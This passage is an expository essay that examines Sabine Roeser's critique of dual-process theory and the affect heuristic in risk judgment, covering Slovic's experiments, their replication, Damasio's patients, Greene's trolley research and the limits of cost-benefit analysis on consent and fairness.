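# Sabine Roeser's critique of dual-process theory and the affect heuristic in risk judgment

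## The affect heuristic and the two-systems account of risk judgment

Sabine Roeser is a philosopher at Delft University of Technology who writes on the ethics of risky technologies such as nuclear power and cloning. She holds that people can learn something true about a risk through emotions such as indignation and compassion, and that psychologists of risk are wrong to treat feelings as quick reactions that analysis should correct.

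The view Roeser attacks grew out of research on risk perception, the psychological study of how people judge dangers. This research began in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when psychologists compared people's judgments with the formal rules of decision theory and found large departures. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced many of these to heuristics, mental shortcuts that often work well but sometimes mislead. For instance, people use the availability heuristic when they judge how common a cause of death is by how easily examples come to mind. Paul Slovic, a psychologist at the University of Oregon and the institute Decision Research, at first assumed, like most of the field, that the public is biased wherever its judgments depart from the formal rules. According to Roeser's *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), his own data led him to doubt this.

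### What laypeople mean by "risk"

*Rating the Risks*, an early report from Slovic's group, describes a study in which four groups rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. Three groups were laypeople (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a local club) and the fourth was experts. Each participant gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others relative to it, so an item rated 200 was judged twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk. The club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the laypeople did. The experts rated X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier than the laypeople did.

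The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlations for the lay groups were between 0.50 and 0.62. Roeser reports a finding of Slovic's which suggests that ignorance of death rates does not explain the laypeople's ratings. When he asked for annual deaths, laypeople's estimates were close to those of experts, and the two groups differed only when he asked about "risk".

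Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people's estimates of deaths were consistent but skewed. People overestimated rare causes, underestimated common ones and exaggerated certain specific causes. There was also a factual dispute about nuclear power. Almost 40 percent of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, while the official Reactor Safety Study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. *Rating the Risks* attributes much or all of the gap between perceived risk and expected deaths for nuclear power to this fear of disaster. Few of the other 29 items had comparable disaster potential, so this fear cannot explain the lay ratings as a whole.

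All four groups also described the hazards in much the same way on nine further characteristics, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether they dread it. They saw nuclear power as involuntary, uncontrollable, catastrophic and dreaded. The researchers could predict the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly from dread, lethality and the deaths they expected in normal and disastrous years, but the experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. So the experts and the laypeople largely agreed on what nuclear power is like, but disagreed on what counts as "risk".

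Slovic's list of such considerations eventually grew to 18. It included a fair distribution of risks and benefits, voluntariness, the availability of alternatives, and the difference between a single catastrophe and a steady toll. He proposed that laypeople's perception of risk might differ from the experts' without being wrong. Roeser agrees with him on this point, although she criticizes his account of the affect heuristic.

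Dread, however, is a feeling, and it was among the best predictors in the early studies. The risk consultant Peter Sandman noted in 1989 that it correlated with voluntariness, controllability and fairness, and combined these into what he called "outrage". Such correlations do not show whether people dread a hazard because others impose it on them unfairly or call it unfair because they already dread it, a question that matters a good deal for Roeser.

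### Affect as a shortcut

Slovic's later work examined the feelings themselves. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) define affect as a quality of goodness or badness that a person feels, consciously or not, and that marks something as positive or negative. They call it a "faint whisper of emotion" and distinguish it from the visceral emotion of fear. They illustrate it with how quickly a reader senses the feelings associated with the words "treasure" and "hate".

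On their account, the images in a person's mind carry positive and negative tags of varying strength. These tags form an "affect pool", which the person consults when making a judgment. A person who relies on the affect heuristic uses this overall impression as a shortcut, judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Weighing the pros and cons would take more time and attention, so the shortcut is most tempting when the question is complex or the person is preoccupied.

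Suppose a woman reads that nuclear plants produce waste that stays dangerous for thousands of years, and nuclear power now feels worse to her. Asked how beneficial it is, she consults the same feeling and gives a lower answer than before, although she has learned nothing about its benefits. Reading that accidents are rare should improve the feeling and so raise the benefit she perceives. News about benefits should likewise affect the risk she perceives, lowering it if she hears that the benefits are large and raising it if she hears that they are small.

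Slovic's group developed this account to explain why people in surveys saw less benefit in activities they thought were riskier. The finding was puzzling because societies tend to forbid things that are both dangerous and useless, so actual risk and benefit should rise together if they are related at all. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Slovic asked people to rate activities on scales such as good to bad and nice to awful, in addition to rating their risks and benefits. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse.

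That result fits the affect heuristic, but Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) acknowledged another possible explanation in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. People asked only about risk may work out the net balance of risk and benefit and report that instead. This would answer the wrong question, but it would be a product of reasoning and need not involve feeling. Their two experiments tried to separate these explanations.

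### The experiments and the prediction that failed

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits of 23 items on seven-point scales. About half had 5.2 seconds per item and watched a clock run down, while the others had no time limit. Time pressure should weaken the link between risk and benefit if the link came from careful thought, and strengthen it if it came from feeling.

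The inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger under time pressure, though how much depends on the measure. Finucane and colleagues first calculated the correlation between each student's own risk and benefit ratings. It averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference that only approached statistical significance. They then tested, for each item, whether the students who thought it riskier also thought it less beneficial. This difference was larger, with an average correlation of −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 in the hurried group and close to zero in the other. Five years later, Slovic and colleagues wrote that the inverse relation "increased greatly" under time pressure, which describes the second measure better than the first. The sample was small, and the students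 without time pressure also answered quickly, with the hurried group finishing only about a fifth faster.

The second experiment tested the four predictions. More than 200 undergraduates at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each student then read a short text about each technology, with the same message in all three: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The students then rated the risks and benefits again. Finucane and colleagues reasoned that an analytic reader should not change the benefit rating after reading a text about risk, because it didn't mention benefits.

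After reading that nuclear power had a good safety record, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02. In ten of the twelve combinations of text and technology, the risk or benefit rating that the text did not address moved in the predicted direction. The two exceptions were texts describing low benefits, one about nuclear power and one about food preservatives.

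Individual responses followed the predicted pattern less consistently than the averages did. Only half of the 657 attempts to change a student's mind about the attribute in the text succeeded. When they did, the student's rating of the other attribute moved as predicted in 45 percent of cases, did not change in 31 percent and moved the opposite way in 23 percent. Fewer than one in four attempts therefore produced the full predicted pattern.

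In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated this second experiment with far more people, 1,552 after exclusions. They registered their plans in advance, used the original texts and the same three technologies, and recruited one sample in the United States and another in the United Kingdom. They replaced the original method of counting successes with a statistical model that accounts for each person giving several answers.

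The inverse link held up. Averaged over the two kinds of text, people who read that an attribute was high ended with the other rating 1.15 points lower, on the ten-point scale, than people who read that it was low (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.27). For comparison with the original, the replicators also correlated the shifts in the two ratings across the twelve combinations. They obtained −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one, where the original figure was about −0.75. Those correlations look enormous because they rest on twelve averages, which hide the scatter among individuals. The average changes in the unmentioned rating give a better idea of the size of the effect:

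| What the text said | Predicted change in the other rating | Average change found |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The last prediction, that reading about low benefits would make a technology seem riskier, failed. The text made participants see the technology as less beneficial, but their perception of its risk shifted only slightly, and Efendic and colleagues count this as no change. The original experiment also failed to confirm this prediction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about low benefits may not evoke much feeling. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, and judge accordingly. If the second suggestion is right, participants relied on a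 belief about how the world works, which is the kind of thinking the affect heuristic is supposed to replace.

A more basic limit is that neither team measured how participants felt about the technologies. They changed the information, observed the ratings and inferred that feeling linked the two. Efendic and colleagues warn that their experiment, like the original, does not show that affect mediates the effect, and that a cognitive explanation remains possible. For example, people may treat "risky" as another word for "bad" and "beneficial" as another word for "good", in which case the meanings of the words alone would make the two ratings oppose each other. Finucane and colleagues had conceded in the original paper that neither of their experiments ruled out cognitive strategies.

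People who rate both risks and benefits in one sitting might give opposite ratings merely to seem consistent, but other work has ruled this out as the explanation. In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, which Slovic co-authored, Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020) had one group of Swedish adults rate only the risks of 64 activities and another group rate only the benefits. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was −0.86, almost the same as the −0.85 in a third group that rated both. The inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit is therefore about as secure as any finding in this field. The hypothesis that a feeling produces it is reasonable, but the support for it is indirect.

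### Two systems

Slovic places the affect heuristic within dual-process theory, which holds that there are two kinds of thinking. System 1 is fast, intuitive and largely automatic, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and governed by rules such as those of logic and probability. The psychologist Seymour Epstein, on whom Slovic draws, called them the experiential and rational systems and held that they run in parallel and interact. Slovic and colleagues apply this division to danger, calling the instinctive response "risk as feelings" and the response based on reason and scientific deliberation "risk as analysis". The affect heuristic belongs to risk as feelings because the experiential system is based on affect.

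An experiment by Veronika Denes-Raj and Epstein illustrates a conflict between the two systems. Participants could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls, one with 7 red beans in 100 and the other with 1 in 10. Many chose the bowl with seven, and said they knew the odds were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans.

The theory also explains the time-pressure result, since a hurried person has less time to use System 2, and it suggests that people who habitually check their first impressions should link risk and benefit less strongly. Skagerlund and colleagues tested this with a battery of cognitive measures and found that the strength of the link was associated mainly with cognitive reflection, the ability to notice and override an intuitive error. This result supports the claim that an intuitive process is at work, but it does not establish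 that the process is emotional, because many quick intuitions, such as that the bigger box is heavier, involve little or no feeling.

Roeser describes dual-process theory as a contrast between an emotional system that is quick but unreliable and a rational system that takes effort but yields reliable knowledge. She lists Slovic among those who adopt the theory, but his own account of it is more favorable to feeling than her description. Slovic and colleagues find "strong elements of rationality in both systems". People used intuition to judge whether an animal was safe to approach long before probability theory existed, and analysis came later as a way to improve on intuition. Slovic and colleagues also doubt that anyone can use analytic thinking rationally without some guidance from affect.

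### How far to trust public feeling

Even so, Slovic thinks feelings need a check. In one series of studies, he and his colleagues asked experienced forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a mental patient. When another expert estimated that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41 percent of the clinicians refused. When the expert instead wrote that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so, 21 percent refused. The two statements describe the same risk, but the first brought to mind frightening images of violent people, and the clinicians' training did not prevent this effect. According to Roeser, Slovic concludes that risk as analysis should correct risk as feelings, but without discarding emotions, because they show us what we value.

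Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, trusts feelings much less than Slovic does. In Roeser's account of his 2005 work, he stresses that emotions lead to probability neglect, in which people react to how bad an outcome would be and ignore how likely it is. He would evaluate risks by quantitative methods such as cost-benefit analysis, which ranks options by their total expected benefits minus their total expected costs. On this account, Sunstein would use analysis to make the judgment itself, while Slovic uses it to correct a judgment that feeling has helped to form.

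A third position is that governments should respect public feeling without assuming that it is right about anything. Roeser attributes one version to George Loewenstein and his colleagues, who argue that the emotions of laypeople deserve respect because we live in a democracy. Others give the more tactical reason that a technology needs public support. Roeser objects that policymakers who give way to public emotion as a brute fact assume, like those who ignore it, that there is nothing in the emotion to discuss.

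Slovic's position is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because he thinks that feelings carry information about values. But he defines affect as a faint sense that something is good or bad. Someone with only that sense about a nuclear plant could not say whether she objects because it might kill thousands or because nobody asked the people who live beside it. Indignation is more specific, at least if Roeser is right that an emotion includes a judgment about its object.

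## Roeser's case that emotions are judgments as well as feelings

Roeser's argument against dual-process theory starts from guilt. A man who feels guilty has an unpleasant feeling, the "pangs" of guilt, and also believes that he has done something wrong. Roeser holds that guilt requires both. If he calmly notes that he broke a promise, he does not feel guilty, and if he has a knot in his stomach but no thought of wrongdoing, he may only be hungry. Her argument runs as follows:

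1. Dual-process theory assigns emotion to the fast System 1 and rational judgment to the slow, reflective System 2.
2. Guilt consists of a feeling together with a judgment that one did wrong.
3. Guilt therefore has features of both systems.
4. So emotions like guilt belong either to both systems or to neither.

Roeser suggests a "system 3", with a question mark, in her lecture slides *Moral Emotions and Risky Technologies*. The classification matters because emotions that do not belong to System 1 need not share its reputation for unreliability.

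### The theory behind the example

According to the cognitive theory of emotion, an emotion includes a judgment about its object. In an article for The Philosophers' Magazine, Roeser describes this theory as the dominant approach in emotion research. She cites the psychologists Nico Frijda and Klaus Scherer, who hold that emotions contain appraisals of a situation, and the philosophers Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that emotions contain or are judgments of value.

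Supporters of the theory disagree about how the feeling and the thought fit together. Roeser attributes to the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid the view that the thought comes first and the feeling follows. The psychologists Robert Zajonc and Jonathan Haidt reverse the order. Roeser herself thinks that the two are inseparable aspects of an emotion.

Her argument needs this last view. If Reid is right, a dual-process theorist can describe guilt as a sequence in which System 2 produces the judgment that one did wrong and System 1 produces the pang. The guilt example does not rule this out. It shows that people would not call a pang "guilt" without the belief, but the belief and the pang could still be separate states that can each occur alone.

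Another problem for the theory is that some people know flying is safe but are still terrified of it. If fear includes the judgment that flying is dangerous, these people hold two contradictory beliefs. Solomon discusses this case in his foreword to Roeser's collection *Emotions and Risky Technologies* (2010), where he proposes that people appraise danger at two levels, one largely unconscious and bodily, the other conscious and responsive to evidence. He may be right, but his proposal divides the mind in much the same way as dual-process theory does.

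Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, objects in the same collection that emotions can blind judgment, which is hard to explain if the emotion is itself a judgment. He instead says that an emotion can be rationally related to a person's beliefs and commitments. For example, someone's horror at nuclear power may fit her commitment to peace and her belief that the technology could help countries build weapons. The disagreement matters little for debates about risk, because on both views it makes sense to ask an emotional person for her reasons.

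### Gut reactions and considered emotions

Roeser's argument from guilt is incomplete because System 1 also produces judgments. For example, people can tell at a glance that a face is angry. An emotion could therefore include a judgment and still be fast and unreflective. To place guilt outside System 1, Roeser has to show that reflection can produce or change it.

Roeser makes her case by distinguishing moral emotions from gut reactions. In *Intuitions, emotions and gut reactions in decisions about risks*, Roeser (2010) argues that emotions can be both the source and the result of ethical reflection. For example, an engineer might think over an old decision for weeks before she starts to feel guilty about it. Quick responses can also be based on reasons. In her chapter of the 2010 collection, Roeser points out that people can internalize a conclusion they reached by deliberation and later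 respond without thinking it through again.

It is hard to deny that some emotions come from reflection, and this refutes the claim that all emotion is quick and automatic. But it does not show that such emotions are common or reliable. Ronald de Sousa, a philosopher whom Roeser cites in support of the rationality of emotions, agrees that emotions play a part in both intuitive and analytical thinking. According to Roeser's summary of his chapter, he thinks this makes their status more dubious, because they do not have the speed of intuition and the reliability of analysis.

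### Whether the argument touches Slovic's experiments

Slovic could accept everything Roeser says about guilt, because by "affect" he means a faint sense that something is good or bad. The Oregon students who rated food preservatives probably felt no indignation about them, and a faint feeling could have moved their ratings whether or not guilt contains a judgment. Roeser seems to see the difference, since she asks whether Slovic's examples of affect in marketing, such as the word "natural" on food packaging, are really emotions or mere gut feelings.

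Roeser's argument is a stronger objection to Slovic's division of responses to danger into instinctive reaction and analysis. For example, a resident who has spent years reading about a nuclear waste site may be indignant at how the authorities chose it, and her indignation is neither instinctive nor a calculation.

In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Roeser (2020) accepts Slovic's findings but interprets them differently. She thinks the emotional responses he studied reveal moral values. The affect-heuristic experiments cannot support this interpretation, because a rating on a ten-point scale does not show what judgment, if any, the feeling contained.

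### Which dual-process theories the argument reaches

Psychologists define the two kinds of thinking differently, and Roeser's argument works against only some of the definitions. It clearly applies to Kahneman's later work, in which he came to treat System 1 as fast, intuitive and emotional, and System 2 as emotionally neutral, as Volz and Hertwig (2016) report in *Emotions and decisions*. It applies equally to Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), who argue in *Our multi-system moral psychology* that the division between affective and cognitive processes picks out the same structure in the moral mind as the division between intuitive and conscious ones. If people can arrive at guilt through conscious reflection, these two divisions do not coincide.

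Other theorists leave emotion out of the definition. In 2013 the psychologists Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich proposed that fast processes run automatically and do not need working memory, the limited store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, while slow processes do. They listed emotion only among the features that often accompany these processes, with basic emotions accompanying fast ones and complex emotions accompanying slow ones. They could count guilt as a complex emotion, so the example would not contradict their theory.

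Cushman (2013) drops the contrast between emotion and reason. On his account, one system attaches value directly to actions from past experience, and the other uses a model of the world to work out the value of outcomes, and feeling could accompany either.

The lecture notes *Does emotion influence moral judgment or merely motivate morally relevant action?* require even less, counting two processes as distinct if different conditions influence whether each occurs. They also cite Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin's review of experiments, which found that feelings such as disgust have at best a small effect on moral judgments made at the same moment. The notes suggest that feelings matter over a longer period, by supplying material for moral reasoning, much as watching objects move shapes people's ideas about physics. This gives emotion a large role in moral thinking without abandoning dual-process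 theory, but Roeser thinks that emotions also take part in the reasoning itself.

Some critics doubt that there are two kinds of thinking. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that features such as speed, lack of awareness and lack of effort do not reliably occur together. *Rethinking Moral Judgment* (2026) holds that the contributions of reason and affect to moral judgment differ more in degree than in nature. If these critics are right, emotions such as guilt indeed fit neither system, but the same is true of many other mental processes.

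Wim De Neys, a psychologist who accepts the distinction between fast and slow thinking, denies that correct answers to reasoning problems require slow thinking. His experiments suggest that people often reach by intuition the answers that theorists thought required deliberation. This supports Roeser's case more than the guilt example does, because it weakens the assumption that fast responses are poor.

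### Damasio's patients

Roeser also argues that people need emotions to judge well, citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio. He studied patients who had been pleasant and considerate until brain damage made them rude and thoughtless. As Roeser describes them, their IQ scores had not dropped and they still knew in the abstract that one should not lie, steal or kill. But they no longer felt emotions and could not make moral or practical judgments in concrete situations.

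Roeser mistakenly locates the damage in the amygdala and places the amygdala in the prefrontal cortex. The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe, and Damasio's best-known patients had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, describes the condition correctly. Damasio's group later found that people with amygdala damage also did badly on its gambling task, so Roeser's version is not wholly wrong about the gambling. However, the changes of character she describes occurred in the patients with prefrontal damage.

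Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues introduced that task, the Iowa gambling task, in 1994. A player receives $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards from four decks. Each card wins $100 in two of the decks and $50 in the other two, but some cards also carry a loss. The losses in the $100 decks are so heavy that ten cards cost the player a net $250, while ten cards from the $50 decks earn a net $250. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while the prefrontal patients keep going back to the $100 decks. Healthy players also start to sweat slightly before they reach for a bad deck, and the patients do not. Damasio calls such bodily signals somatic markers and thinks they steer people away from bad options.

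Roeser concludes that the patients have no inhibitions about risk, and that emotions keep the rest of us from taking outrageous risks. Later work makes this less certain. Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned healthy players more closely in 2004 and found that they usually knew which decks were better by the time they chose well, so unconscious signals may not have guided them. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah noted that the bad decks begin with a run of wins, which players must learn to distrust. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, prefrontal patients did as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have trouble giving up a preference they have already formed.

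In another game, weaker emotions were an advantage. Volz and Hertwig describe an experiment in which people repeatedly chose between keeping a dollar and investing it, which gave them an even chance of losing it or gaining $2.50. Investing was the better choice on average. Patients with damage to brain regions linked to emotion earned more than healthy players, apparently because the prospect of a loss bothered them less. Volz and Hertwig conclude that the value of emotions depends on how well they suit the situation, and that emotions are neither rational nor irrational in themselves.

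None of these games involves right and wrong. Even in the games, the patients may not have failed in judgment, since Bechara's group reported in 1997 that some patients worked out which decks were bad and kept choosing them. Perhaps people need emotion more to act on their knowledge than to acquire it. On moral questions, the studies that Volz and Hertwig review suggest that patients with ventromedial damage are more willing than others to approve of, for example, smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. Patients who approve are still making a concrete moral judgment, though not one most people would make.

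Mackenzie adds that the damage seems to leave younger patients morally incompetent. This would make sense if people need emotions to learn morality but can keep much of what they have learned when the emotions fade. The cases are good evidence that emotion normally contributes to moral judgment, but they do not show that it is always necessary. In her reply to critics, Roeser says that she argues for the importance of emotions, not their necessity, and accepts that abstract ethical reasoning does not require them.

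### The dispute with Greene and Singer

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene draws a very different lesson from research on the brain. Much of the research he draws on uses the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Most people say that pushing him would be wrong, although they would pull a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person instead. Greene and his colleagues scanned the brains of people considering such cases. Cases of killing someone at close quarters produced more activity in regions associated with emotion, while impersonal cases produced more in regions associated with reasoning.

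Refusing to push the man is a deontological judgment, which appeals to rights or duties. Approving of it because more people survive is a utilitarian judgment, and cost-benefit analysis follows a similar logic. Greene argues that deontological judgments come mainly from emotion and deserve less trust. He also suspects that philosophers who defend them invent their reasons afterwards. He compares this to an experiment in which people chose among identical pairs of pantyhose. They tended to prefer those on the right, but said they chose them for their superior knit or sheerness.

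The philosopher Peter Singer uses Greene's findings to argue that utilitarian judgments are superior because they come from reason. He thinks the reluctance to push the man is left over from a time when people could kill each other only at close range, and has no moral significance.

Roeser replies that an emotional origin does not discredit a judgment. In her view, Greene's findings instead point to the limits of utilitarianism and cost-benefit analysis, because emotions alert people that it is wrong to deliberately sacrifice someone for the benefit of others.

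She is right about the origin. A judgment's origin in emotion counts against it only if emotion is a poor source of moral judgments, and a brain scan cannot show that. The scans may not even have detected emotion. As Volz and Hertwig explain when discussing other imaging studies, activity in a brain region reveals a particular mental process only if the region is active only during that process, and researchers have not established such a match. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* also disputes that Greene has found a strong statistical link between emotion and deontological thinking.

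But Roeser cannot infer from the same findings that cost-benefit analysis leaves something out. She also needs a moral argument that sacrificing the man is wrong, which is the point in dispute. Greene and Singer likewise need a moral argument that it makes no difference whether one kills with one's hands or with a switch. The brain-damaged patients do not settle the matter, because Greene can say that they reason without interference, and Roeser can say that they have lost sight of the person who dies.

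Greene has since relied less on the contrast between emotion and reason. Blumenthal-Barby's *Cognitive (neuro)science and bioethics* summarizes a later article in which Greene warns against automatic thinking, which is often heavily emotional, and recommends controlled thinking in some situations. Roeser can answer that a considered emotion is not automatic. Haidt's interviews suggest, however, that many moral reactions are automatic. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgments and intuitions*, he asked people about a brother and sister who once have consensual, well-protected sex and come to no harm. People were convinced that this was wrong but could not find a reason. Their reactions apparently did not result from reflection, though Roeser has shown that emotions can.

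The evidence that controlled thinking favors utilitarian answers is mixed. In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Cummins and Cummins (2012) found that people gave fewer such answers when they had less time to decide. But Bago and De Neys (2019) reported that most people who gave a utilitarian answer after deliberating had already given it in their first, hurried response. *Lecture 09*, from a course on moral psychology, ranks their study among the most compelling evidence against a dual-process theory of moral judgment.

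### Errors that may not be emotional

Roeser also argues that psychologists blame emotion for errors it does not cause. Dual-process theory puts both emotions and quick mistakes in System 1, and she thinks this leads researchers to assume that a quick mistake must be an emotional one. In her 2010 chapter, she gives the example of people, including experts, who misunderstand a risk stated as probabilities but understand it when it is stated as counts of cases. She attributes the misunderstanding to the harder mathematics, not to emotion.

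Roeser is also skeptical about a finding that people judge a gamble's attractiveness more by the chance of winning than by the sum at stake. Slovic argues that this is because a probability produces a clear feeling, since people know where it falls between zero and one, whereas they cannot tell whether $9 is a lot. Roeser answers that it is reasonable to be unsure about a sum with nothing to compare it to, and asks what evidence shows that feeling plays any part.

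The history of the field supports her. Volz and Hertwig point out that Tversky and Kahneman said little about emotion in their 1974 account of biases, and that researchers added heuristics involving feeling to the list only much later.

Even the affect heuristic may be an example, since the replication by Efendic and colleagues left open a cognitive explanation for the link between people's ratings of risk and benefit. This is awkward for Roeser because she too cites Slovic's research as evidence that emotions shape the public's view of risk. She believes these emotions explain why laypeople notice moral considerations that experts miss. If feelings had little effect on the ratings, these experiments do not support her argument.

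## Whether emotions reveal unfairness, missing consent and irresponsibility

Suppose two plants each expose 100,000 people to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, so each causes one death on average. The first plant exposes volunteers, who know the danger and accept $120 each to bear it. The second exposes nearby residents, who gain nothing from the plant and were not asked for their consent.

Most people would think the second plant worse, but in professional risk analysis the two risks are equal. Hansson (2004) explains in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that analysts usually calculate a risk by multiplying the probability of an unwanted event by a measure of how bad it is.

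A simple cost-benefit analysis also rates the plants equally. Suppose each plant earns its owners $50 million before they pay anyone for bearing the risk, and analysts value a death at $10 million. A 1 in 100,000 chance of death then counts as a $100 loss.

| | Owners | People exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plant (paid volunteers) | $38 million | $2 million | $40 million |
| Second plant (residents) | $50 million | −$10 million | $40 million |

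The volunteers' pay cancels out in the total because they gain what the owners lose. Hansson (2010), in *Cost–Benefit Analysis*, traces such results to the assumption, which the method shares with utilitarianism, that one person's gain can fully make up for another's loss. Analysts also apply monetary values from one setting to another. When the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed a limit on arsenic in drinking water, it valued lives by the extra pay that male workers receive for dangerous jobs. In effect, it valued the risk to residents by the pay that volunteers accept for taking risks.

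Roeser objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores fairness, autonomy and motives. She uses "motives" to mean whether a danger comes from intent or negligence, or arises despite responsible conduct. If the second plant were dangerous only because its owners had skipped inspections, its expected death toll would still be one. She adds that a possible catastrophe can be morally worse than a steady toll with the same expected harm. People can work to reduce traffic deaths year by year, but they may be unable to stop a nuclear meltdown once it has begun.

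### Whether a better total could capture consent

Defenders of risk-cost-benefit analysis blame the people who use it. Shrader-Frechette (2005), in *A Defense of Risk-Cost-Benefit Analysis*, points out that analysts can count an unfairly distributed risk as more costly than a fairly distributed one, give extra weight to the worst-off, or reject an option that violates rights before they calculate anything. She knows of no economist or policymaker who wants to decide by the total of costs and benefits alone.

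Weighting by income does separate the two plants if the owners are richer than the people they expose. If each dollar counts double for the people exposed, the first plant's total rises to $42 million and the second's falls to $30 million. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes a 2024 Food and Drug Administration analysis that used such weights as the first of its kind in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. The Biden administration had included such weights in its guidance to agencies. According to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* (2025), the White House budget office rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version.

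However, weights of this kind do not capture consent. If the owners of the second plant sent every resident $120 but still did not ask them, the gains and losses in the analysis would match those of the first plant. Weighting them by who gains and who loses could not then distinguish the two plants. Some residents might have refused the money, but an analyst who applies a standard value of $100 to everyone would not discover this. Hansson describes an alternative that requires each person to gain more than they lose, which would rule out the original second plant but permit this version.

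Shrader-Frechette describes a more drastic method, which she credits to Ralph Keeney. Analysts could assign a value of negative infinity to the results of any action that violates a moral principle, such as a ban on imposing risks without consent. This takes consent into account, but it would forbid nearly everything, because almost every road and factory puts somebody at risk who has not agreed to it. It also could not rank two options that both violate the principle. A finite penalty avoids these problems, but someone has to decide how large it should be, which is a moral judgment that the calculation cannot supply.

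Roeser's criticism is therefore sound for the totals that analysts usually compute. Hansson notes that defenders of cost-benefit analysis refer to all-inclusive analyses much more often than anyone carries them out. Other defenders tell him that the method covers only part of a decision, and that questions of justice belong in a separate discussion. Roeser could accept this as long as the separate discussion takes place and influences the decision.

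### How emotions could provide moral knowledge

The example of the two plants supports the claim that fairness, consent and responsibility matter. Roeser also claims that people need emotions to notice these considerations, but someone could accept the first claim and reject the second. Shrader-Frechette and Hansson, whom she cites as allies on the ethics of risk, defend their importance with ordinary arguments.

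Roeser's second claim rests on a theory she calls affectual intuitionism. Ethical intuitionists hold that moral arguments must end in basic beliefs that people are justified in holding without inferring them from other beliefs. Roeser's example is the belief that all human beings have equal worth. Traditional intuitionists think people grasp such truths through reason, much as they grasp the axioms of mathematics, but Roeser thinks these basic beliefs are typically moral emotions. As a moral realist, she also thinks moral beliefs are true or false regardless of what anyone believes.

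Roeser compares moral emotion to color vision. Hayenhjelm (2020) sets out the comparison in *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?*. A woman who can see colors looks at a tomato, sees red and, unless something makes her doubt it, believes that the tomato is red. If her belief is true and justified, she knows the tomato's color. Similarly, a woman who can feel indignation hears about the second plant and feels indignant for the residents. Her indignation includes the belief that the owners are wronging them. If that belief is true and justified, she has moral knowledge.

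Roeser says that moral truths depend on empirical facts, and that people need observation and science to establish those facts, logic to reason consistently, and emotion to grasp what matters morally. The woman has to learn from the residents or the permit records, not from her emotions, that nobody asked the residents for their consent. Emotions reveal at most that the lack of consent matters, though they may also prompt someone to check the records.

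The comparison between emotions and color vision has a weakness. People with normal sight mostly agree about colors, and someone who misjudges a color in poor light can look again in better light. But Hayenhjelm observes that one person may see cruelty where another sees justice, because they bring different moral beliefs to the same event. Looking again will not settle their disagreement, so Roeser needs another way to tell a correct emotion from a mistaken one.

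### Whether emotion explains what laypeople notice

Roeser argues that laypeople understand the ethics of risk better than experts do because laypeople's judgments of risk involve emotions. She says these emotions make laypeople more sensitive to considerations like those on Slovic's list than experts who rely mainly on quantitative methods.

A simpler explanation is that the experts in *Rating the Risks*, who had noticed that nuclear power is involuntary, may have left consent out of their ratings only because the technical definition of risk they had learned leaves it out. Experts also probably have the relevant feelings, since Roeser herself cites a survey in which scientists worried more about nanotechnology than the public did.

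To test her explanation, researchers would have to measure emotions in both groups and check whether people who felt more also noticed more. The studies that come closest looked only at the public. Huijts (2018), in *The emotional dimensions of energy projects*, surveyed 271 people who lived near the Netherlands' first public hydrogen fuel station, in Arnhem. The city had not involved them in the decision. They rated their anger, fear, joy and pride about the station from 0 to 5, and answered questions about its safety, the fairness of the permit procedure and the distribution of benefits and drawbacks.

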